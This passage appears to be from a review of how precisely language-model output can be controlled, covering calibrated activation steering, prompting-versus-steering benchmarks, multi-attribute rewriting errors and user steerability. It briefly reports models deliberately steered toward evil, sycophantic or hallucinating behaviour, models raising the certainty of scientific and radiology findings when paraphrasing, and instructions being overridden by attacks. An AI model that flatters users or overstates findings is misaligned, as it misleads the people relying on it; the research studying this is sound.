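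Requesting a particular level of a behaviour is difficult partly because the vectors differ in length. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports that their raw lengths vary between behaviours and between layers, so it also gives each strength as a relative measure, which makes the size of the push comparable across layers and models. The effect on behaviour still depends on the vector's direction. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five traits and found that neither the length of a vector nor the depth of its layer predicted how the model would respond. Someone therefore has to measure what each strength does before a user can request a level.

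### Persona Dosing

*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to add a control to a trained model. A user chooses a trait, such as sycophancy, and requests a score from 0 to 100. The system looks up the steering strength that produced that score on average in earlier measurements.

Instead of a fixed vector, the system uses a small extra network, the controller. It takes a description c of the trait and the current activations h, and calculates which way to move them:

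dh/dt = v_θ(h, t, c).

The movement lasts for a "flow time" T, which plays the same role as λ. The program moves the activations in three steps, and the controller recalculates the direction before each one. Each step adds T/3 times the controller's output, or half the output when T = 1.5. One controller handles seven traits (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, optimistic, impolite, humorous and apathetic), and the language model stays unchanged.

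To train the controller, Jin and colleagues instructed the language model to show a trait, kept answers with a trait score of at least 50, and taught the controller to make such answers likely without the instruction. They varied T at random during training but kept the example answer the same. The training therefore did not tie values of T to levels of the trait, unlike SteerLM's training, where examples came with the levels that users would later request.

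The levels come from measurements after training. For each trait, the model answered ten questions at 13 values of T from 0 to 3, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers. The average score at each T gives a response curve. Chance variation can make a measured curve dip where the true one rises, and some scores would then correspond to several values of T. Jin and colleagues therefore use isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls.

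Suppose the average scores at T = 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25 are 20, 34, 30 and 50. The drop from 34 to 30 breaks the rule, so the method replaces both with their average, 32. The fitted curve runs through 20, 32, 32 and 50, with straight lines between the points. To find the strength for a requested score r, the program inverts the curve:

T(r) = the smallest T at which the fitted score is at least r.

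A request for 41 is halfway between 32 and 50, so T is set halfway between 1.0 and 1.25, at 1.125. A request for 32 gets T = 0.75, the start of the flat stretch. A request for 60 is above the curve, so the program marks it as unreachable.

### How close the requests come

Jin and colleagues requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each of the seven traits, or 28 requests per model. They tested the reachable requests on ten new questions, with ten answers to each. The last column counts requests for which the answers also had a mean coherence (how intelligible they are) of at least 75 out of 100.

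| Model | Reachable requests | Mean error on these | Reachable and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 points | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 points | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 points | 13 |

For sycophancy on Qwen, requests of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced means of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. This scale is usable because the means rise clearly with each request and are never off by more than about seven points. Control of hallucination on the same model was weaker. Requests of 40, 60 and 80 produced means of 39.0, 55.6 and 61.3, so raising the request from 60 to 80 raised the mean by only 5.7 points. The test was also small, with ten questions per trait, and the upper ends of the uncertainty ranges for the mean errors were between 8.5 and 11.1 points.

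Gemma had the smallest error but could reach only half of the requests. Unreachable requests don't count towards the error, so a model with a narrow reachable range can look very accurate. Some targets were too high for the controller, and others were lower than the model's usual behaviour. The controller can only add a trait, so a model that is already optimistic can't follow a request for 20% optimism. Each model could reach only one of the four optimism targets.

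It is unclear how much of this accuracy depends on the controller, because a response curve works just as well with an ordinary mean-difference vector. Jin and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen with three traits, after training the controller further. The controller reached 11 of 12 requests with a mean error of 6.2 points, and the vector reached 9 with a mean error of 8.2, but these errors cover different sets of requests. On 17 Llama requests that both methods could reach, scores from three other model judges showed no clear difference in accuracy, but the judges rated the controller's answers 12 to 16 points higher on coherence.

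The controller's main contribution therefore seems to be a wider steering range, though this advantage depends on the trait. When Jin and colleagues chose the strongest setting that kept coherence at 75 or above, Qwen's score for evil was 71.5 with the controller and 3.3 with the vector. The vector did slightly better on sycophancy and clearly better on hallucination.

Each model needs its own curve. A sycophancy score of 40 requires a T of 0.38 on Llama, 1.11 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. Training the controller further also changes the curve. On Qwen, the T required for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Jin and colleagues didn't test a T of 1.49 on the new controller, but that controller scored 80.6 at a T of 1.18, so 1.49 would probably have overshot the target of 60 by more than 20 points.

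### Averages, and who does the scoring

The calibration applies to the average over many questions and answers, so a single answer can be far from the target. In one example, a user tells Llama that smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom. Sample answers for requested agreement levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 scored 14.6, 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3. The answer at 40, which should have shown moderate agreement, said "I couldn't agree more with your insightful observation", even though answers at that setting averaged 38.1.

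Steering with a single strength generally has uneven effects. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that mean-difference vectors shift behaviour in the wrong direction on 30% to 50% of inputs. The average effect can still look acceptable despite many such failures. Effects also vary within an answer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares methods by a concept score for each token. With one strength for all tokens, the average score can match the target while individual scores vary widely. Methods that calculate a separate strength for each token have almost no spread, but equal token scores don't guarantee that a reader will find the answer equally joyful.

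The other limitation is the scoring. GPT-4.1-mini scored both the calibration answers and the test answers, so the measured error can't show the judge's biases. Jin and colleagues did not check the scale against human ratings. The coherence score measures only whether an answer is intelligible, not whether it is true.

Some behaviours can be calibrated without a judge. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steers models that play economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A researcher can request a switching point, the offer at which the model changes from rejecting to accepting. The program first tries widely spaced steering strengths, then narrows the range by binary search until the measured switching point is close enough to the request. This works without a judge because anyone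 can read the switching point from the model's choices, whereas humour and formality have no natural unit of measurement.

Binary search and an isotonic fit (a curve that never falls) both assume that more strength produces more of the trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* found this for autonomy and deference, up to a point where the output abruptly broke down. For eagerness to use tools, moderate strengths made performance worse, and high strengths produced a different kind of behaviour. An isotonic fit would treat such a dip as noise and smooth it over. For persistence and caution about risk, steering only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user without replacing it with another action, and calibration cannot produce a behaviour that does not appear at any strength.

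### Would it be easier to ask?

Jin and colleagues compared their controller with other forms of activation steering, but not with a written instruction such as "agree with the user a little". Instructions have turned out to be a strong competitor. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested them against steering and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated questions. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the question and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

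score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency).

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and one with a 0 on any measure gets 0. A method therefore can't do well by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the question.

Prompting averaged 0.894, and the fine-tuning methods scored between 0.615 and 0.741. ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector that Wu and colleagues introduced, scored 0.543. The mean-difference vector scored 0.239, although it was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contains a concept, so a direction that identifies a concept well can still be poor at producing it. Raising the strength reduced relevance for every steering method.

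Moving to the larger model also raised prompting's score from about 0.71 to 1.07, while the mean-difference vector's score stayed at 0.24. Larger models follow instructions better, so prompting may have an even bigger lead on the far more capable models people use now.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited sparse autoencoder features, which had averaged only 0.165 on AxBench. They used supervision to select and label the features, and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

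Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further by studying how an instruction changes the activations. They found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method calculates a separate strength for each token:

â = a + α · max(0, a·w + b) · z.

Here z is the steering vector, and the learned weights w and b determine how much of it to add, based on the current activations. The user can still adjust the overall strength α. The method is trained to match the activations that a successful instruction produces. The version that steers every layer scored 1.120 on AxBench with the larger Gemma model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. At the same level of coherence, it also outperformed prompting on personality traits, slightly for two Llama models and clearly for a Qwen model (83.9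 against 71.6 out of 100).

The results were mixed for instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections. On the larger Gemma model, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Some of these instructions contain a number that a single vector can't express, and excluding those instructions made the comparison more favourable to steering. Combining prompting with steering worked better than either alone, succeeding up to 93.1% of the time on the larger Gemma model, but it made the answers less coherent on some models.

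### What else changes

AxBench measures damage only through relevance and fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, present SteerScope, an evaluation that covers much more. It compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models with 11 measures of side effects:

- relevance, fluency and obeying exact instructions
- knowledge, language understanding and simple mathematics
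- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

Yang and colleagues divide the loss on each measure by the length of its scale, then average the 11 results. A fall in fluency from 2.0 to 1.8 on its two-point scale counts as a loss of 0.1, as does a fall in mathematics from 60% to 50%.

Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. It also damaged the models, lowering their scores by an average of 0.11 and 0.12 per measure, or about a tenth of the full scale. No steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. The method won on AxBench, but that benchmark left out most of this damage.

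The average depends on how much each measure counts, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no method beat prompting on both concept and side effects. When they favoured weightings in which only a few measures mattered, the share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. A developer who cares about a single ability might therefore reasonably choose a method other than prompting, especially since the methods' ranking varies by measure.

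The following results are for the larger model, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All columns use the two-point scale. The last column shows how much relevance fell when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. Persona Dosing's controller is based on FLAS, a general-purpose design.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
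|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

Steering with the mean-difference vector reduced the relevance of answers almost as much as it increased expression of the concept. In other languages, most methods still expressed the concept, but their answers were less relevant to the question.

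Stronger interventions generally did more damage, but on the smaller model some weak ones slightly improved the score on a test of general knowledge. Steering in the opposite direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the concept and the knowledge are entangled inside the model, since a harmless small disturbance would have had the same effect in both directions.

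Steering only part of an answer may limit the damage. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering just the first few tokens, sometimes only one, often keeps much of the effect and preserves general abilities better than steering the whole answer. Each new word the model generates depends on the earlier ones, so a joyful opening can keep the rest of the answer joyful without further steering.

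### Broad traits and exact words

A concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge is a matter of content, while most attributes concern manner. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested requests at three levels of detail. For personality, the broadest request might be to express autonomy, the next to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest to use the word "self-authored". They again combined concept, instruction and fluency scores into a harmonic mean, this time out of 4. These are the personality results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

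| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

On broad traits, even the simplest vector matched prompting. Its poor average in such comparisons therefore comes largely from requests for exact wording. Exact wording is the easiest thing to put in an instruction, and few people would want a graded control for it. Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for each method beforehand, so a user who had to guess the strength would get worse results. Softness, warmth and formality are more like the broad traits than like exact wording, so the case for steering them is stronger than AxBench suggests.

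These comparisons reward methods for making a concept clearly present, and none tests whether a method can produce a requested level of it, such as 40 out of 100. The scores also come mostly from model judges. When Wu and colleagues had five people rate a sample of AxBench answers, the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another person, but neither correlation is high enough to support fine distinctions between levels.

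### Access and cost

The choice among the three approaches often depends on access. Anyone who can type to a model can prompt it. Activation steering requires a way to read and change the model's activations, which in practice means an open model or a provider that offers steering as a feature. Fine-tuning requires the parameters or a provider's training service.

| | Prompting | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
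|---|---|---|---|
| Average AxBench score, Wu and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.24 for mean difference, 0.54 for ReFT-r1 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Work beforehand | Writing an instruction | Collecting contrasting examples, sometimes training a vector | Collecting examples and training the model |
| How a user sets a level | In words, such as "slightly" | With a number, after measuring a response curve | With a number, if training included labelled levels |

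A mean-difference vector takes very little work to make. Yang and colleagues found that it keeps a relatively large share of its effect with a few examples, while LoRA and the method of Heyman and Vandeputte need more to approach their full effect. Calibration adds work. Jin and colleagues generated and scored 1,170 answers to draw the curves for three traits for the retrained Qwen controller, and they would have to do so again after every update. This is still far less work than fine-tuning a separate model for each level.

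An instruction takes almost no effort to write but is easier to override, as Castillo and colleagues' attacks showed. Heyman and Vandeputte describe activation steering as more robust to such attacks, since the program keeps adding the vector whatever the text contains. They also warn that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards from earlier training.

Persona Dosing's calibration could also work for prompting. A response curve needs only a list of settings and a score for each, and the settings could be instructions that range from "agree slightly" to "agree enthusiastically". A developer without access to the activations could measure how strongly the model agrees under each instruction and use the one that produces the level closest to the user's request. This control would be coarser than a continuous strength, but that may be worthwhile where prompting does less damage.

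## Does the output change as much as requested, and only in the way requested?

A language model asked to make a text harder to read may make it barely harder, or may also make it much more formal. Jin and colleagues compared requested and measured levels for only one trait at a time, and the side effects Yang and colleagues measured were mostly losses of ability rather than changes in other attributes. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to change several attributes at once and measured how far, and in what direction, each rewrite moved from the original.

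### Splitting the error in two

Each attribute has a scale from 0 to 1, so a text becomes a point with one coordinate per attribute. Take a text with a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and the same formality as before, and the model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both:

- start z₀ = (0.3, 0.4)
- target v = (0.7, 0.4)
- result z = (0.6, 0.6)

The steering error ‖z − v‖ is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. This error has two parts, one along the line from the start to the target and one at right angles to it. The part along the line is 0.1, because the difficulty stopped at 0.6 instead of 0.7. The part at right angles is 0.2, because the formality rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

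Miscalibration is the part along the line divided by the size of the requested change:

miscalibration = 0.1 / ‖v − z₀‖ = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

The rewrite fell short by a quarter of what the user wanted. A difficulty of 0.8 would give the same value, since overshooting counts as much as undershooting.

The side-effect share, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the part at right angles divided by the distance that the text actually moved:

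side-effect share = 0.2 / ‖z − z₀‖ = 0.2 / √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.2 / 0.361 = 0.55.

This share is the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual one, and the angle here is about 34 degrees. It is not a percentage of the change, because distances at right angles don't add up to the total. A share of 0 means the text moved along the requested line, and 1 means it moved entirely sideways.

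Either number can be misleading on its own. A model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1. A model that raises only the formality, by only 0.02, has a side-effect share of 1, although hardly anyone would notice the change.

### Four attributes and 2,048 requests

Chang and colleagues chose attributes that a program can compute by rule, so that errors in the measurement would not look like errors in the control:

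- Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59, which approximates a US school grade.
- Formality compares the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Lexical diversity is the average length of a stretch of text before its words repeat too often.
- Length is the number of words.

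The scales cover the middle 95% of 8,303 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and episode summaries. Difficulty ranges from grade 2.8 to 12.9, so a step of 0.1 on its scale is about one school year. Length ranges from 78 to 1,509 words.

The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each. Each goal was to change three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and keep the fourth the same. Chang and colleagues drew the goals evenly from the whole space because a benchmark built from real conversations would hardly test the rarer requests. For example, people often ask for a text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for one that is more formal and shorter.

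The prompts expressed the goals in words, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Before computing the errors, the program sorted the scores into bands that match these words, so a model prompted with "much" did not have to match an exact target such as 0.62. The prompts also said "You MUST not change anything else", even if the result sounded awkward.

When three attributes change at once, the side-effect share also counts changes made in the wrong proportions. Suppose a user wants difficulty to rise by 0.4 and length by 0.2, but the model raises difficulty by 0.2 and length by 0.4. The share is then 0.6, even though the model changed only the attributes the user wanted changed. High values in the main test therefore don't come only from changes to attributes that the user wanted to keep the same.

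### Better calibration, but large side effects

Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. Picking levels at random would give 0.770. Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.455 for the version with 70 billion.

Side effects hardly decreased with model size. The lowest median share for any model was Llama 3.3's 0.718, an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested and actual movement. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

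Part of the miscalibration comes from the wording, since "slightly" has no agreed size. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested this by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to set how much of a worker's time should go to innovation. Requests for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" more time all led to a median of 50%, while "moderately" led to 45%. When the prompt gave the current level as 75%, all ten words in the test led to 80%. A user who chooses "slightly" over "somewhat" may therefore get the same result. Requests with an exact number always produced that number.

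When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to change only the difficulty of a text, its rewrites drifted from easy and informal towards hard and formal. Vague words can't explain this change in formality. In ordinary writing, hard texts tend to be formal. Requests that followed this tendency, such as harder and more formal, had a median steering error of 0.404, compared with 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as harder but less formal.

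The training text is probably not the only source of such links, as the model seems to add some of its own. Several pairs of attributes rise together in the source texts. But when Chang and colleagues removed the influence of the source text and the request in a small analysis of Llama 3.1's rewrites, many of the remaining correlations had the opposite sign.

### Instructions, repeated tries and retraining

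More detailed prompts improved only calibration. For the small Llama 3.1, Chang and colleagues added concrete editing advice, such as combining short sentences, and dropped the instruction to change nothing else. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444, about the level of the model nearly nine times its size. Side effects stayed severe under every prompt they tried.

Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a program keeps the one closest to the target, reduced the error. The best of four answers from the small Llama had a median error of 0.404, lower than a single answer from any model in the test. The small Llama can therefore write good rewrites but seldom does. Each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so further gains require many more answers.

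Reinforcement learning can make the good rewrites more common. Chang and colleagues trained the small Llama on 3,072 requests to change either difficulty or formality and leave the other alone. For each request, the model wrote 64 answers, and the program kept the eight closest to the target and the eight furthest from it. Training made the close ones more likely and the distant ones less likely. The table gives averages for 1,024 requests on new texts. The last two rows come from models trained to reduce only one part of the error.

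| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 answers | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error cut that error by 60%, to well below the level reached with 128 tries. Nearly all of the reduction came from better calibration. Before training, the model's average miscalibration was about the same as if it had returned every text unchanged.

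The side-effect share rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The first figure is flattering, because the untrained model copied the source text word for word in 13.2% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. Without the copies, its average would have been about 0.17. The trained model never copied, so its side effects were about as large, relative to the change it made, as those of the untrained model's real rewrites. (These shares are much lower than the 0.718 in the main test, but that test had four attributes and harder requests, so the two are not comparable.)

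Rewarding only one part of the error made the other part worse. The model trained only to reduce side effects almost eliminated them, but its miscalibration was 1.463, which is worse than doing nothing.

Chang and colleagues also asked the trained model to change both attributes together, a kind of request it had not been trained on. They report that the difference in side effects between requests that followed the attributes' usual correlation and requests that went against it fell from 0.114 to 0.005, and they take this as a sign that the model controls the attributes more independently.

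| Request | Side-effect share before training | Side-effect share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes in the same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Attributes in opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |

The gap closed mainly because the model got worse at the requests that had been easy. Performance on requests against the correlation improved by only 0.013. One explanation is that the untrained model tended to raise difficulty and formality together, which helped with requests to raise both, and training removed that tendency. That would be a kind of independence, but training did not make control against the correlation much more precise.

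Two rewrites show what the model learned. One request was for more formality and less difficulty. The untrained model used much longer words, which alone raised the reading level by about seven grades. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, so the reading level fell overall. The other request was to make a news text less formal. The trained model added filler such as "totally" and "like", and the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The text rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6 on a formula that counts long sentences as difficult.

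### How newer models do

Several tests from 2026 used newer models than Chang and colleagues did. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) asked for five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. They checked whether jargon, the number of separate facts and length rose at every step.

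| Model | Jargon | Facts | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

The criterion is strict, since a whole set fails if one of its four steps is wrong. For Claude with reasoning, jargon rose in at least 77% of cases at every step, and in 99% at the first. The intended readers were also close in expertise, and it is not obvious how an answer for a postdoctoral researcher should differ from one for a senior researcher. When the levels ran from a child to an expert, Claude with reasoning got the jargon in order for 80% of questions, but no model got all three measures in order for more than 34%. Models controlled length easily in both versions of the test, but the other signs of complexity often did not follow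 the requested order.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked three small commercial models for passages of a given length at one of five reading levels, each defined as a range of school grades. With a single prompt, the passages fell within the requested range in 21% to 32% of cases, although their length was usually within about a tenth of the request. The passages were about two to three grades too easy at the two easiest levels, about six grades too hard at the middle level, and about nine to twelve grades too hard at the top two.

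So the models responded too strongly to the request. This affects how to interpret a result in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), which compared a steering method with numerical instructions such as "formality: 2/7". On most of 35 attributes, a model judge's scores rose more steeply with the setting under steering than under the instructions. A steeper response makes the settings easier to tell apart, but it is more accurate only if the response to the instructions was too flat.

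Models' general tendency to write difficult text may add to the overshoot. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that rare word combinations and other features that make text difficult are more common in most leading models' output than in paraphrases of it. It did not test whether users can reduce this tendency.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the misses by measuring and editing in a loop. A program computes the reading grade, and the model replaces words or restructures sentences to bring the grade closer to the target. The program accepts an edit only if the grade has moved toward the target and the text keeps enough of the names, numbers and keywords. The loop reached the target range in 92.5% to 98.8% of cases, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average. For one model used in both tests, the rate rose from 21.1% to 98.8%.

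The comparison is not quite fair, because the loop started from existing passages while the single prompts had to produce new ones. The loop also stops when the score is right, so a high success rate on that score is expected, and Zhou and colleagues say they have not shown that the texts are easier or harder for people. Their check for lost content would accept a rewrite that turned an increase of 20 percent into a decrease of 20 percent, since the number is still there. But where a program can measure the attribute, the loop corrects miscalibration without retraining. Best-of-N sampling also needs such a program, and it uses more compute.

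The results above are for models from 2025, several of them the small, cheap versions. Stronger models were available by the end of 2026 and may well follow such requests more closely.

### When is a side effect an error?

In the test by Chang and colleagues, any change in an attribute that should have stayed the same counts as an error. That is fair, because their prompts told the model to change nothing else. Most people who ask for a harder text don't specify that. If they don't mention formality, they may want it to stay the same, or they may not mind if it changes. In AlignDiff, the planner for simulated robots, users specify which they mean with a mask. If the user in the worked example masks formality to show that they don't mind, the steering error of the same rewrite falls from 0.22 to 0.1.

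Users sometimes want a change in one attribute to change another as well. Panigrahi and August had 16 people, mostly with a research background, try a slider for the complexity of answers. When they lowered it, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter answers. For most of them, length was part of what "complex" meant. A control that simplified the words but kept the length fixed would technically have no side effect, but it would do less than most of them wanted.

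Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*. They argue that if people can tell two attributes apart well enough to request them separately, a good control should deliver them separately, however closely the model links them internally. They asked three open models with 11 to 14 billion parameters for five levels of an attribute, and a model judge ranked the results. When Gemma 3 wrote stories at different levels of clarity, the rank correlation between the requested and judged order was 0.92, but it fell to 0.35 when the prompt also specified a level of politeness. The correlation fell much less for other combinations. For humour in Qwen3's stories, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.90 when the prompt also set persuasiveness.

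Their standard depends on knowing which attributes people tell apart, and human ratings can settle that. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote sentences about good and bad deeds with varying numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05). For several open models the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.46, because the models gave lower grammar ratings to grammatically correct sentences about bad deeds. The closed models did not make this mistake, though some rated objects as less valuable when the sentence described a wrong. These links are errors because people don't make them. When the researchers reversed the direction for morality in the open models' activations, the grammar ratings came closer to the human ones.

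By the same reasoning, some links are acceptable, such as the close one between correctness and helpfulness in human ratings. The link between difficulty and formality is a less clear case. The rewrite with longer words and shorter sentences shows that the two formulas' scores can move in opposite directions, but an editor who makes a text harder might also make it more formal without thinking about it. Chang and colleagues did not have people rewrite the same texts, so it is unclear how much of the drift a careful human writer would avoid.

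Some side effects are clearly errors but go unnoticed because nobody measures the attribute that changed. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. The models often changed how certain the text sounded, in up to 75% of cases when they turned findings into news. Most models raised the certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiologist's possible explanation became a definite one.

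Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Prompts written to prevent such shifts reduced but did not eliminate them. A model judge made these comparisons. On a sample that 129 people had also rated, it agreed with their consensus better than the average rater did.

A change from "may be" to "is" would not show up in the four attributes in Chang and colleagues' test, except perhaps as a tiny difference in length. It helps to show users such changes directly. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool with style sliders, highlights every word that a slider adds, removes or alters.

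### What a model can produce and what a user can reach

A large steering error doesn't show whether the model was unable to write the requested text or the user was unable to get it. Chang and colleagues avoided extreme targets, but some combinations of levels may still have been impossible for a given source text. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two problems. They write the user's total loss as a sum:

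best possible − obtained = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − obtained).

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose a user would rate the ideal picture 10, the best picture the model can make 8, and the picture they end up with 5. The user loses 2 points because of the model's limits and 3 because the model is hard to steer.

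To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues asked people to reproduce a picture that the same model had generated, so the goal was certainly within the model's abilities. Across ten image models, 277 participants worked on 554 pictures, with five attempts at each. Other people judged the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

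Much of the participants' improvement was luck, since rephrasing a prompt is partly a slow, manual form of best-of-N sampling. Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. The best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the participants' improvement when the model had as many attempts as the participants, and 87% when it had 20.

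A smaller study with five language models gave similar results. Participants tried to get a model to reproduce a specific rewrite of a headline that it had written earlier, without using any of the words the rewrite had added. Raters were very satisfied with the outcome 17% of the time, and the last attempt was not reliably better than the first. Reproducing one specific headline is harder than reaching a level of formality, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an attribute control would fail. But they show that a model can produce much more than people can get from it by typing prompts.

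Users got closer to the image they wanted when, instead of rewriting the prompt, they chose between the current picture and two variations of it over several rounds. Reinforcement learning with simulated users set how large the variations should be, depending on the round and on whether the user had just accepted a suggestion. In a study with 500 people and an older image model, the final picture was closer to the goal than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for rewriting prompts, and the average improvement was about twice as large. Guan and colleagues' local method also makes small changes to what is on the screen, but there the user names the attribute to change.

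## Do people perceive what the setting says?

Most of the steering errors so far are distances on a scale that a program or a model calculates. Two walks may score 0.3 and 0.5 for softness on such a scale and both be loud enough to wake someone in the next room. Only people's own judgments can establish whether they notice a difference on that scale, and whether it is as large as they asked for.

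### One model in three roles

AlignDiff, the planner for simulated robots, uses the same attribute model to label the recordings that the planner learns from, pick the best candidate plan and grade the finished movement. A good grade is therefore weak evidence, because a mistake in the attribute model affects the behaviour and the grade in the same way.

The model's score is z = h + b, where h is the level that people would perceive and b is the model's error. If the model overrates softness by 0.3 whenever a robot walks with bent knees, recorded bent-kneed walks with a perceived softness of 0.5 carry the label 0.8. The planner therefore learns to produce such walks when a user requests v = 0.8. The selection step then favours them, and the final grade is 0.8. The measured error |z − v| is 0, but viewers would perceive an error |h − v| of 0.3. Persona Dosing, which uses one model judge throughout,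 has a similar weakness.

*ScoreDial* (Tang, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this gap can become in image generation. The team wanted to generate images with a requested level of a quality that people had rated, such as how slip-resistant a tyre tread or how translucent a bar of soap looks. For each of four qualities, they fitted a scorer to people's ratings of between 100 and 479 images and used it to guide the image generator. They also fitted a second scorer to the same ratings, using a different vision network, but did not use it to generate images. Mistakes peculiar to the first scorer should therefore not affect the second, although both would inherit any flaw in the ratings.

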